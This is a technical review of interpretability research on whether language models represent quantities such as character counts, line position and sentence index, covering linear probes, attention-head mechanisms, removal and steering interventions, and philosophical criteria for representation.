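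Gurnee and colleagues do not report this test for character counts. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) ran it on Qwen 2.5-32B for the number of words in a bracketed list. A ridge probe on a late layer had a mean error of 0.20 words under ordinary cross-validation on lists of 3 to 15 words. They also fitted a probe to lists of 3 to 10 words and tested it on lists of 11 to 15. Its average prediction stayed at about 9.9 for every longer list in all four layers they plotted, and it never rounded to the right answer. When they instead left out one length at a time, so that the probe had to interpolate rather than extrapolate, it identified the missing length more than 70% of the time for lengths 11 to 14.

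Ait Hou and colleagues conclude that the model has no single direction for list length that extends indefinitely, but their result does not establish a smooth curve. The probe had only 320 training lists for 5,120 dimensions, so it could combine many directions that each mark particular lengths, even if a straight axis also existed. In the late layers, the predictions may also have flattened because the probe relied on the upcoming digit. They probed the point where the model is about to answer, and Qwen writes numbers one digit at a time. The correct next token is "1" for every list of 10 to 15 words, so a probe that relied on it would predict about 10 for all of them. This explanation is less likely for the fourth layer, where the predictions also flattened.

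### The curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku

For character counts, the evidence of a curve is more direct. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 hidden states at each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components held 95% of the variance of these 150 averages. In the first three components, the averages trace something like a helix, and in the other three a more complicated twist. (The 95% refers to the averages, so it does not mean that six dimensions hold most of the variation between tokens.)

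A sparse dictionary, which breaks hidden states into a large set of features with few active at once, showed the same structure. Ten of its 10 million features responded smoothly to the character count. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges got wider further along the line. Usually two features were active at a time. Rebuilding the hidden states from these ten features alone reproduced the curve closely, with slight kinks.

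They also trained a logistic classifier with one class for each of the 150 counts. After layer 1, its root-mean-square error was 5 characters, about the same as the linear regression's estimated error, so the curve did not make the regression noticeably less accurate. The curve shows up in the classifier's weights, where six components hold 82% of the variance, and in its scores. For instance, the score for a count of 60 falls as the true count moves away from 60, then partly recovers further out.

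Compression can explain this pattern. With 150 dimensions, a model could make each count similar to its neighbours and unrelated to all the others. If the counts lie on a circle, the best approximation in fewer dimensions keeps the lowest-frequency sine and cosine waves of the similarity pattern and drops the rest. A sum of a few waves cannot be zero everywhere away from its peak, so weaker peaks appear on either side. For Haiku's curve, such waves capture at most ten percentage points less variance than the same number of principal components.

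### Counting characters and finding the edge

Several attention heads in the first two layers compute the character count. Each of these heads in layer 0 first attends to the previous newline. One does so for about four tokens, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. The amount of attention left on the newline gives a rough count of tokens, which each head converts to characters using the average token length, with a correction if the tokens it attends to are unusually long or short. Five heads in layer 0 together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across both layers reach 0.97.

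This resembles the counting mechanism that Haviv and colleagues proposed for global position, except that the count starts at the newline rather than the beginning of the text. The correction for token length is the best evidence that the model tracks characters. Without it, the curve might reflect only the number of tokens since the newline. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) show in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* that such confusion is common in arithmetic, where they attribute 81% of the shapes they tested to a related quantity rather than the one they probed.

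The curve is useful when the model compares the count with the line width. Newline tokens carry a similar curved code for the length of the line they end. Suppose both codes are circles, with the count at angle $\omega c$ and the width at angle $\omega k$. An attention head can rotate the count by a fixed angle $\omega\varepsilon$ before taking the dot product, which gives

$$\text{score} = \cos\big(\omega(c + \varepsilon - k)\big)$$

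The score peaks when $k = c + \varepsilon$, so the head attends most to the newline when $\varepsilon$ characters remain, whatever the width. If the count and width were single numbers, the dot product would be proportional to $ck$, which would keep growing along a line of any given width, with no peak near the edge.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this with real, less regular curves. One head is not enough, because its output is similar with 5 and 17 characters remaining. The outputs of several heads with different offsets add up to a two-dimensional curve that separates all the distances that matter.

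The network's late layers represent the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit on the line from words that do not. On real text, this boundary predicted newlines with an AUROC of 0.91. Some of the error occurs because Haiku sometimes mispredicts the next word.

### Changing the count

Gurnee and colleagues first deleted the leading components of the count averages from the hidden states at one early layer, and compared this with deleting random subspaces of the same size. Deleting the leading components raised Haiku's loss substantially only where the next token was a newline.

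Their second intervention replaced one count with another. If $\mu_c$ is the average hidden state at count $c$, they changed a hidden state $h$ at the end of the aluminum example to

$$h' = h - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

They substituted the character count at three neighbouring early layers for the last two tokens, keeping their counts consistent. With a substituted count of 40 or less, " aluminum." should fit on the line. The substitution shifted Haiku's prediction between the word and the newline, and changing only the six-dimensional part was enough. A similar substitution in the later representation of characters remaining also changed the prediction.

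These tests are much stronger evidence than the regression score because they change the output in the direction the explanation predicts. However, the substitution used only one example, and the average hidden state at 40 characters also reflects the typical number of tokens by that point. Without the analysis of the heads, the substitution cannot distinguish character count from token count.

Gurnee and colleagues also used the mechanism to predict an unusual failure. In files that list changes to code, the marker "@@" can come before the text whose length matters, and some of the counting heads attend to it as they would to a newline. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum example, without changing the length of the line, disrupted the newline prediction. They then tried 180 two-character strings. Most had a moderate effect on the newline's probability, which was originally 0.79. Strings that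 drew more attention away from the previous newline tended to lower that probability more, and most of the strings with the largest effects were code symbols or delimiters.

The researchers first tried one-dimensional regression probes and made little progress. In hindsight, they write, these probes targeted quantities that the model does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width. They also had not expected the line width to appear only at newline tokens. They used sparse features to identify the right quantities, and only then built successful probes. A low score from a position probe may therefore mean only that the researcher chose the wrong target or the wrong token.

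### Open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeats the probing part on models with public weights, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. The table adds a typical error for each model, calculated by assuming that tokens are spread evenly along the line. Under that assumption, always guessing the middle would give a typical error of 43 characters. Where T-Tech gives newline accuracy only for a model family, the table shows the family's range.

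| Model | Best layer | Peak R² | Typical error in characters | Newline accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 16 | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 17 | 62.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.791 | 20 | – |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.744 | 22 | 36.1% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.724 | 23 | 63.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.491 | 31 | 63.9–75.1% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 35 | 12.3–19.7% |

All of these scores are well below Haiku's, and also below what a probe could achieve by counting tokens. With the token lengths assumed earlier, the number of tokens since the newline would predict the character count on 150-character lines with an R² of about 0.94. The regressions alone therefore provide no evidence that these models track characters rather than tokens.

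A model may have a usable character count even if its linear score is low. Gemma-3-4B scores only 0.491, but its family predicts at least 64% of newlines correctly. The two Pythia models have similar scores, although the larger one is right nearly twice as often. Curvature may be part of the reason. In the first two principal components of Llama-3.1-8B, the average hidden states turn steadily in one direction with a fitted period of about 155 characters, so the end of a 150-character line is close to its start. As noted earlier, a linear regression on the two coordinates of a full circle has an R² of only about 0.61, so a linear probe needs other components to account for the remaining variance.

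The best layer was never one of the first two, and in Gemma-3-4B it was layer 18. T-Tech contrasts this with the very early layers in Haiku. However, Gurnee and colleagues give the regression score for only one layer, so Haiku's score may be higher in later layers.

Using a single text width is a more serious limitation, because the probe cannot distinguish the character count from the number of characters remaining. It also cannot show whether the 155-character period is a property of the model or would change with the text width. T-Tech describes its probing results as correlational and made no interventions.

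The largest GPT-2 model got 19.7% of newlines right, compared with 63.8% for the much smaller Pythia-410m, so size alone does not explain GPT-2's poor results. T-Tech suggests that training data matters more, which is plausible because a model that rarely encounters wrapped text in training would gain little from learning to count characters.

### The same mechanism on other tasks

Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) provide stronger evidence from an open model in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*. They asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences with a given number of words and a given last word. Three attention heads in layer 18 attend from the sentence back to the requested length, and their combined output grows as the sentence nears its end.

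The same heads operate when the prompt does not state a length. Dunefsky and colleagues gave the model two random strings of equal length and then a third, and the model predicted that the third would end at the same length. The first two strings were 30, 40 or 50 characters long. When the hidden states at the closing marks of these strings were replaced with those from strings of 10 to 24 characters, the model predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length.

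Inside these heads, the keys encode lengths along a curve, and the queries encode the current position along a matching curve. Keys and queries align where the position equals the length, as in Haiku. The evidence for this geometry is observational. The intervention replaced the full hidden states at the closing marks, so it shows where the model stores the length but not whether the curved part alone controls the output.

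The study of ordered quantities by Bassi and Tomar, whose results on tables came up earlier, tests the curve's generality more widely. Besides table rows and columns, they probed the depth of nested brackets, the indentation of Python code and the order of magnitude of numbers in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. They conclude that the geometry found in Haiku generalizes in part:

| Quantity | Best test score across the three models | Components holding 90% of the variance of the averages |
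|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 53–57% accuracy | 1 |
| Table column | 98–100% accuracy | 1 |
| Indentation | 94–95% accuracy | 2–3 |
| Table row | 75–82% accuracy | 1–4 |
| Order of magnitude | R² of 0.54–0.69 | 4–5 |

Bassi and Tomar consider bracket depth and table columns the clearest replications because one component holds most of the variance. But this is a poor match for Haiku, whose curve needs six components. A single component dominates when the averages lie nearly on a straight line or when one of them is far from the rest. For brackets in Gemma-2-2B, the average for depth 0 is far from the rest and has its own direction, while depths 2 to 10 are almost identical. This is closer to a detector for "outside all brackets" than to a count. The bracket probes also overfitted badly, with at least 99% accuracy on their training data.

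An outlier could also explain why the first component's share of variance in Qwen3-4B jumps to nearly 100% in the middle layers for both indentation and table rows. The very large activations at the first token, described earlier, follow the same pattern across layers. If the sample included first tokens, they would fall into row 0 or indentation 0 and pull that group's average far from the others. Repeating the analysis without first tokens would show whether they cause the jump.

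They also measured how much each attention head changes the pattern of distances between the averages, on a scale where 0 means no change. For indentation, the largest change was 0.80 in Qwen3-4B and 0.21 to 0.33 in the Gemma models. This is weaker evidence than Gurnee and colleagues had for their boundary heads, which align the character count with a second quantity, the line width. A head can distort a single curve without comparing it with anything.

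A model also does not always use the curve when it has one. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to give the larger of two numbers. The numbers lie on a curve in its hidden states, but changing a hidden state along a single direction was enough to change which number it chose. Deciding which number is larger requires only their order, so a straight axis works. A curve helps when the model must match a particular offset, for example to detect that a line has exactly five characters left.

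Even when a model relies on a straight axis, a probe may find a different one. Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026), in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, trained a one-layer attention model to report the largest number so far in a sequence. A ridge probe predicted each number's value with an R² of 0.981, but the cosine between its direction and the one that controls which number the model selects was only 0.216. A cosine of 1 would mean that the two directions coincide, and 0 that they are perpendicular.

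## From linear decodability to representation

Several steps separate a high probe score from the claim that a model represents a quantity, and each can fail. The full argument has five premises:

1. The probe's score on held-out documents is high.
2. No correlated variable explains the score.
3. The probe did not compute the quantity itself.
4. The model's later computation uses the information that the probe decodes.
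5. Errors in that information produce matching errors in the model's behaviour.

| Premises that hold | Conclusion they support |
|---|---|
| 1 | The hidden states contain information about the quantity, perhaps only through something correlated with it |
| 1, 2 and 3 | The quantity itself is linearly available to later layers |
| 1 to 4 | The model uses the quantity |
| 1 to 5 | The model represents the quantity, even by strict criteria |

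The premises don't have to hold in this order. A model can use a quantity that no linear probe can read. An intervention can also show that a model uses a direction without showing which of two correlated quantities the direction encodes.

### How much information a score guarantees

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, connects probing to mutual information, the amount by which knowing the hidden state $h$ reduces uncertainty about a property $Z$:

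$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

Here $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the property, in bits, and $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the hidden state is known. A classifier's expected loss can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so a low loss guarantees that the hidden state contains at least a certain amount of information about the property.

R² gives a similar lower bound on information. If all 512 positions in a document are equally likely, $H(Z)$ is 9 bits. For a given error variance, a normal distribution has the greatest entropy, so an R² of 0.99 leaves at most 5.9 bits of uncertainty about position, and the hidden state must carry at least 3.1 bits of information about it. An R² of 0.24 gives no useful bound, although any held-out R² reliably above zero means that the hidden state carries some information about position.

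Showing that activations contain information about a property is a weak result. As Harding notes, activations are relatively lossless encodings of the input, so a powerful enough probe could recover almost any property of the text. A linear probe's success is more informative because it also limits how the information can be encoded.

### Correlated variables

Barenholtz's comparison with static vectors, mentioned earlier, shows how much simpler representations achieve under the same ridge decoder. The table covers only places and historical figures that have a vector for their own Wikipedia entry:

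| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error for places | R², year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors, averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia2Vec word vectors, averaged | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 |
| Wikipedia2Vec entry vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

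The entry vectors match Pythia's R² on places, but their median error is twice as large.

Most of the variation in coordinates lies between countries. Predicting each place's coordinates as the average for its country gives an R² of 0.96. Word associations could supply much of this country information, since places in one country share a language, institutions and neighbours.

Barenholtz then removed from Llama-2's hidden states everything a linear map could predict from the static word vectors. The R² for coordinates fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39, while removing random directions with the same total variance barely changed it. Removing country identity instead brought R² to 0.01 or less. But a new probe trained on what remained still ordered places within countries, with a correlation of 0.55 for latitude, compared with 0.35 for the original probe. The hidden states therefore contained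 finer geographic information that the original probe mostly did not use.

Barenholtz describes several limits of the comparison. It can't separate the effects of training data, architecture, training objective, context and vector size. It also can't determine whether Llama-2's advantage comes from richer word associations or from a different kind of structure. The entry vectors have an unfair advantage because each is already matched to the right entity, while a language model has to identify the entity from its name. Barenholtz concludes only that decoding accuracy doesn't establish that language models have internal models of the world, and does not claim that they lack them.

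A weak baseline can hide this problem. Another case in the study involved separating descriptions of pain from similar sentences without pain. An outside review had found that keyword counts reached an AUROC of only 0.73 and concluded that the separation was not lexical. But averaged word vectors reached 0.85 to 0.88, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for the language models.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects that a correlation need not be spurious. Neurons in the first visual area of the brain respond to patterns of light on the retina, yet the brain processes their activity as information about objects. Likewise, a hidden state that encodes only global position still carries information about the sentence number. This is correct, but the difference between encoding global position and encoding sentence number still matters for predicting what the model will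 do. A probe that relies on global position and was fitted to text with 20-token sentences would predict sentence 20 at token 400, even in a document with 10-token sentences, where the correct answer is sentence 40.

Testing a probe where the correlation breaks is therefore informative. Yetman discusses probes that separated true from false statements in a LLaMA model with 72% to 97% accuracy. Their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the statements, in some cases to below chance. Harding allows that, if researchers can't separate two properties even by intervention, there may be no fact about which of them a state represents. Researchers can separate segment index from global position by varying sentence length, so this exception doesn't apply to them.

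### Sums that the probe can do itself

Researchers often prefer linear probes because a powerful probe could compute the answer itself from simpler features in the hidden state. However, a linear probe can also compute positions this way, because a position is a count and a linear probe can count by summing features.

Suppose a hidden state contains one number for each earlier token, which is 1 if that token ended a sentence and 0 otherwise. A linear probe with every weight equal to 1 recovers the segment index exactly, although the model has stored only the locations of sentence endings. Similarly, if the state contained the length of each token since the last newline, a probe could add these lengths to get the number of characters since the newline. High selectivity would not rule this out, because a probe that can add up stored markers may still fail on random labels.

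The usual argument for treating linearly decodable information as represented is that the next layer can do anything a linear probe can, because every query, key and feed-forward unit begins with a weighted sum. Yetman compares this to a scavenger hunt, where an adult can surely follow any clues that a child can. This is a good reason to call the segment index linearly available, but it doesn't show that the model has counted anything or that a later layer ever computes that weighted sum. To establish that, researchers have to find the parts of the model that produce the count, as they did for characters in a line.

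### Properties that the task does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the decision. They then froze the encoders and probed them for tense on new sentences. For one type of encoder, the probe's accuracy was 82.8%, compared with 82.9% after training the encoder on the same amount of ordinary data and 50% by chance.

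Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the encoders started with. When the same type of encoder started with random vectors instead, accuracy was 63.1% with past-tense data and 63.8% with ordinary data. Some information about tense was therefore still present, and accuracy again hardly depended on whether the task could use it.

In a cleaner test, Ravichander and colleagues had encoders compare the first letters of two strings of a's and b's. They inserted a c at a random position in half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Detection was worse in smaller encoders, which suggests that encoders with spare capacity retain irrelevant information.

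These encoders were recurrent networks and simple sums of word vectors, and the probes had a hidden layer, so the numbers don't apply to linear probes on transformers. The logical point still applies, because in a transformer with added position vectors, the first layer receives global position whether or not the task needs it, and the residual connections can carry it to later layers unused.

### Removing a property and watching the output

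In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested directly whether BERT uses a property by removing it from the hidden states and measuring how well the model still predicted words. They trained a linear classifier for the property, projected the hidden states so that this classifier no longer worked, and trained another on what was left. They repeated this until no linear classifier did more than one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

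The results below are for the last layer. BERT's word-prediction accuracy before any removal was 94%, because the words were visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation (41 classes) | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
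| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Of these properties, phrase boundaries are the closest to segment positions. A probe finds them easily, but removing them did no harm. When BERT had to predict words masked in the input, however, removing phrase ends lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. Whether a model uses a property can therefore depend on the task.

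For part of speech, the large gap from the random control is good evidence that BERT uses the property. The evidence for grammatical relations is much weaker, because the procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions and removing random ones did nearly as much damage. Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy did not correlate with a property's importance for word prediction. Six properties are too few to establish a general rule, but the result for phrase boundaries is enough to show that high probe accuracy doesn't imply the model uses the property.

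A removal that has no effect is not conclusive either. Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from each of the first seven layers in turn. Probes on the layers above were only about 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than usual, so the later layers had recovered most of the information from nonlinear or correlated traces. Yetman adds the problem of redundant causes. A model may have two copies of a count and need only one, so removing either copy alone would have no effect.

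### Why removal can damage other information

Suppose that a hidden state consists of two numbers,

$$h_1 = z + n, \qquad h_2 = n$$

where $z$ is position and $n$ is an unrelated property, such as how formal the text is. The two are independent and vary equally. The best linear probe for position has weights $(1, -1)$, because subtracting $h_2$ cancels the formality in $h_1$.

Projecting out this direction leaves a single number proportional to $z + 2n$. This number still depends on position, and a new probe predicts position from it with an R² of 0.2. A second round of removal deletes this number too. That removes the remaining position information, but it also removes formality, which the model could previously read from $h_2$. If the output gets worse, the loss of either one may be the cause.

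A probe's weights serve partly to cancel noise, so they differ from the direction in which the hidden state moves when the property changes. In this example, changing position moves only $h_1$. Deleting $h_1$ alone would remove position completely and leave formality intact.

In a real model, the directions for different properties often overlap, and some overlap is unavoidable when there are more properties than dimensions. Global position and segment index are an extreme case, because removing either will probably remove most of the other. Harding therefore requires a check on the intervention: probes for other properties should give nearly the same predictions before and after it. The intervention should also change the model's output in the expected way. If removing information about singular and plural makes the model give "is" and "are" similar probabilities, that supports the claim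 that the model uses this information. If the model instead moves most of the probability from "is" to "was", the intervention has disturbed something else.

Removal can also produce hidden states unlike any the model normally computes. This may have happened when Dong and colleagues altered the first four tokens.

### What steering leaves open

Steering adds a vector to the hidden state and checks whether the output changes as expected. A successful result shows that later layers respond to the vector, but not that the unaltered model relies on it.

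How much a direction affects the output in ordinary use depends on how strongly the output responds to movement along it and how much hidden states normally vary along it. Suppose the score of some next word rises by 0.5 for each unit of movement along a direction. If a researcher shifts a hidden state by 10 units, the score rises by 5. If hidden states normally vary by only 0.1 units along that direction, this variation changes the score by just 0.05. Nearly all of the 5-point effect therefore comes from variation the researcher added.

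Yetman is more optimistic about steering. For example, when researchers fix a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its original value, the model mentions the bridge and even identifies itself as the bridge. Yetman thinks such features appear to meet every condition for representation. But the effect of a value that far outside the normal range is weak evidence of what the feature does at its usual strength.

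Replacing a value with one from another ordinary input is a better test, as in the character-count interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Comparing the result with the effect of random vectors of equal size also helps. The length-steering experiments described earlier lacked that control.

### Predicting hidden states from properties

Probe scores for different properties don't show which property shapes the hidden states more. In the speech model wav2vec2, linear probes recover the speaker's identity with 94.5% balanced accuracy and individual speech sounds with 70.3%, but the two tasks differ in difficulty and number of classes. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) reverse the regression to put properties on a common scale. They fit a ridge regression that predicts the hidden states from several groups of features at once, then refit it without one group and measure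 how much the unexplained variance, $1 - R^2$, rises.

The two methods can give very different results. In a version of wav2vec2 trained to identify speakers, ordinary probes still decoded speech sounds from the top layers well above chance. In the reverse regression, leaving out the speech sounds barely changed the unexplained variance in those layers, while leaving out the speaker's identity raised it to nearly 1.

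A linear probe's R² measures how accurately position can be read from a hidden state, not how much of the state's variance position explains. If a hidden state has 720 uncorrelated dimensions of equal variance and one of them contains the exact position, a linear probe for position has an R² of 1. Regressing the state on position, however, explains only 1/720 of the total variance, or about 0.14%.

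The reverse regression can also include several correlated properties at once. In BERT, Shen and colleagues found that static word vectors and grammatical features each explained some variance that the other did not, with the word vectors explaining more. They included a word's position in its utterance among the grammatical features but did not test it separately.

For document position, the method could include global position, segment index, local offset, segment progress and static word vectors in one regression. Global position would have a separate predictor for each position, to allow for curved relationships. Where global position and segment index nearly coincide, removing either one would make little difference, so the regression would not show which one matters.

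The number of dimensions in a feature group also affects its measured contribution. Compressing the word vectors from 100 dimensions to 25 reduced their contribution in wav2vec2 to 57% of its original value. Like ordinary probing, the method is observational. A direction with very little variance may still control the output, so a small share of the variance is not evidence that a property has no effect on the model's output.

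### Criteria for representation

Harding gives three criteria for saying that a model's activations represent a property: the activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. Harding treats these as elements shared by many philosophical theories rather than a strict definition. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the same three conditions, citing the philosopher Shea, and treats interventions on grammatical features as preliminary evidence that models meet them.

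The third criterion allows researchers to explain failures. In Harding's example, BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the researcher changes the hidden state so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, while the outputs of probes for other properties stay the same. If the explanation is right, BERT should then assign a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical.

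Yetman accepts weaker criteria, with no requirement about error. A state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. Yetman argues that accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for success. A driver who uses only highways will do well with a map of Toronto that shows only the highways correctly, while a driver who consistently holds an accurate map the wrong way round will consistently get lost.

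These examples show that misrepresentation need not cause failure, but they don't show that a representation could be incapable of error. The faulty map of Toronto still misrepresents the side streets. Harding's criterion requires only that error be possible, so these examples don't refute it. The fifth premise in the list above is stronger, because it requires evidence that errors in the state affect behaviour.

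Yetman also objects that Harding ties representation to a single task. A map helps its owner travel between any two points in the city, and a representation should likewise help explain behaviour across many tasks. This requirement is useful for position, because a count that affects only one prompt is less convincing as a representation than one that helps a model break lines at every width.

An even weaker view equates representing with carrying information. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes the long tradition behind it, in which smoke carries information about fire and thermometers about temperature. On that view, a successful probe would be nearly enough to show representation. But Yetman points out that a map also carries information about the ink available where it was printed, and no one uses it to represent that. If every decodable property counted as represented, hidden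 states would represent a great many things that don't affect what the model does.

### Low scores and nonlinear codes

The survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that researchers commonly take low probing performance to mean that a property is absent. For a linear probe, this conclusion is often wrong.

A linear probe can fail just because of how the labels are chosen. Othello-GPT is a small model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Yetman recounts that researchers first tried to decode whether each square was black, white or empty, and only nonlinear probes succeeded. Later researchers labelled each piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and a linear probe worked.

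For example, let $m$ be 1 if a piece belongs to the player about to move and −1 otherwise, and let $t$ be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The piece's colour is then the product $mt$, with 1 for black. If a hidden state contains $m$ and $t$, and the two are independent and balanced, a linear probe has an R² of 1 for ownership and 0 for colour, even though the hidden state determines both exactly.

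Segment progress has a milder version of this problem because it is a ratio. Suppose that an encoder's hidden states contain the exact local offset and the exact length of the sentence, and nothing else about progress. If tokens are spread evenly through their sentences, the best linear probe for progress has an R² of about

$$R^2 = \frac{1}{1 + c^2}$$

where $c$ is the standard deviation of sentence length divided by its mean, with every token counted once. For $c = 0.5$, this is 0.80, which equals the best score that Lequeu and colleagues found. An encoder could therefore have complete information about a token's place in its sentence and still score no higher. (As shown earlier, one that only recognizes tokens near sentence boundaries could score about the same.)

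Chi and colleagues' untrained attention layer is the extreme case, since its output carries position but the best linear R² is zero.

*Language Models as Models of Language* describes probing as giving an upper bound on the relevant information a model could use. This is true in that a model may not use everything a probe can decode, but later nonlinear layers can extract information that a linear probe misses. Elazar and colleagues similarly overstate the case when they write that a model can't use information on which a probe does no better than chance. That claim is reasonable for the last hidden state if only a linear prediction head follows, but not for earlier layers.

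Low scores have some value as evidence. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative result can be more informative than a positive one, and Yetman considers the failure of many different probes strong, though not conclusive, evidence of absence. The RoPE encoder's best linear R² of 0.32 for global position is much weaker evidence of absence. It shows that a weighted sum of hidden-state dimensions recovers position poorly, and a nonlinear probe on the same hidden states would test whether they contain more positional information.

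### The premises applied to four quantities

The table applies the five premises to the best linear score for each quantity. The first three rows refer to Lequeu and colleagues' encoders and the last to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

| Quantity | Held-out R² | No correlated variable explains it | Probe did not compute it | Model uses it | Errors match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global position | 0.99 | Yes | Unclear | Not tested | Not tested |
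| Segment index | 0.95 | Not shown | Unclear | Not tested | Not tested |
| Segment progress | 0.80 | Not shown | Unclear | Not tested | Not tested |
| Line character count | 0.985 | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Partly |

Wording alone could not plausibly reveal a token's global position in an unseen document to within about 15 places. However, if the model with added vectors stores positions as a lookup table, a linear probe can recover position, but the model may not treat it as a quantity.

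The segment-index probe lacks a position-only baseline, and the progress probe's score could come from tokens near punctuation. Either probe might also combine boundary markers that the model never combines.

The evidence for character count is stronger because Gurnee and colleagues traced the attention heads that produce it, and their interventions on it changed the newline prediction as expected. However, the researchers introduced the errors in the count themselves. A stricter test would start with lines that Haiku breaks in the wrong place without intervention, check whether the decoded count is wrong by a matching amount, and see whether correcting the count moves the newline.
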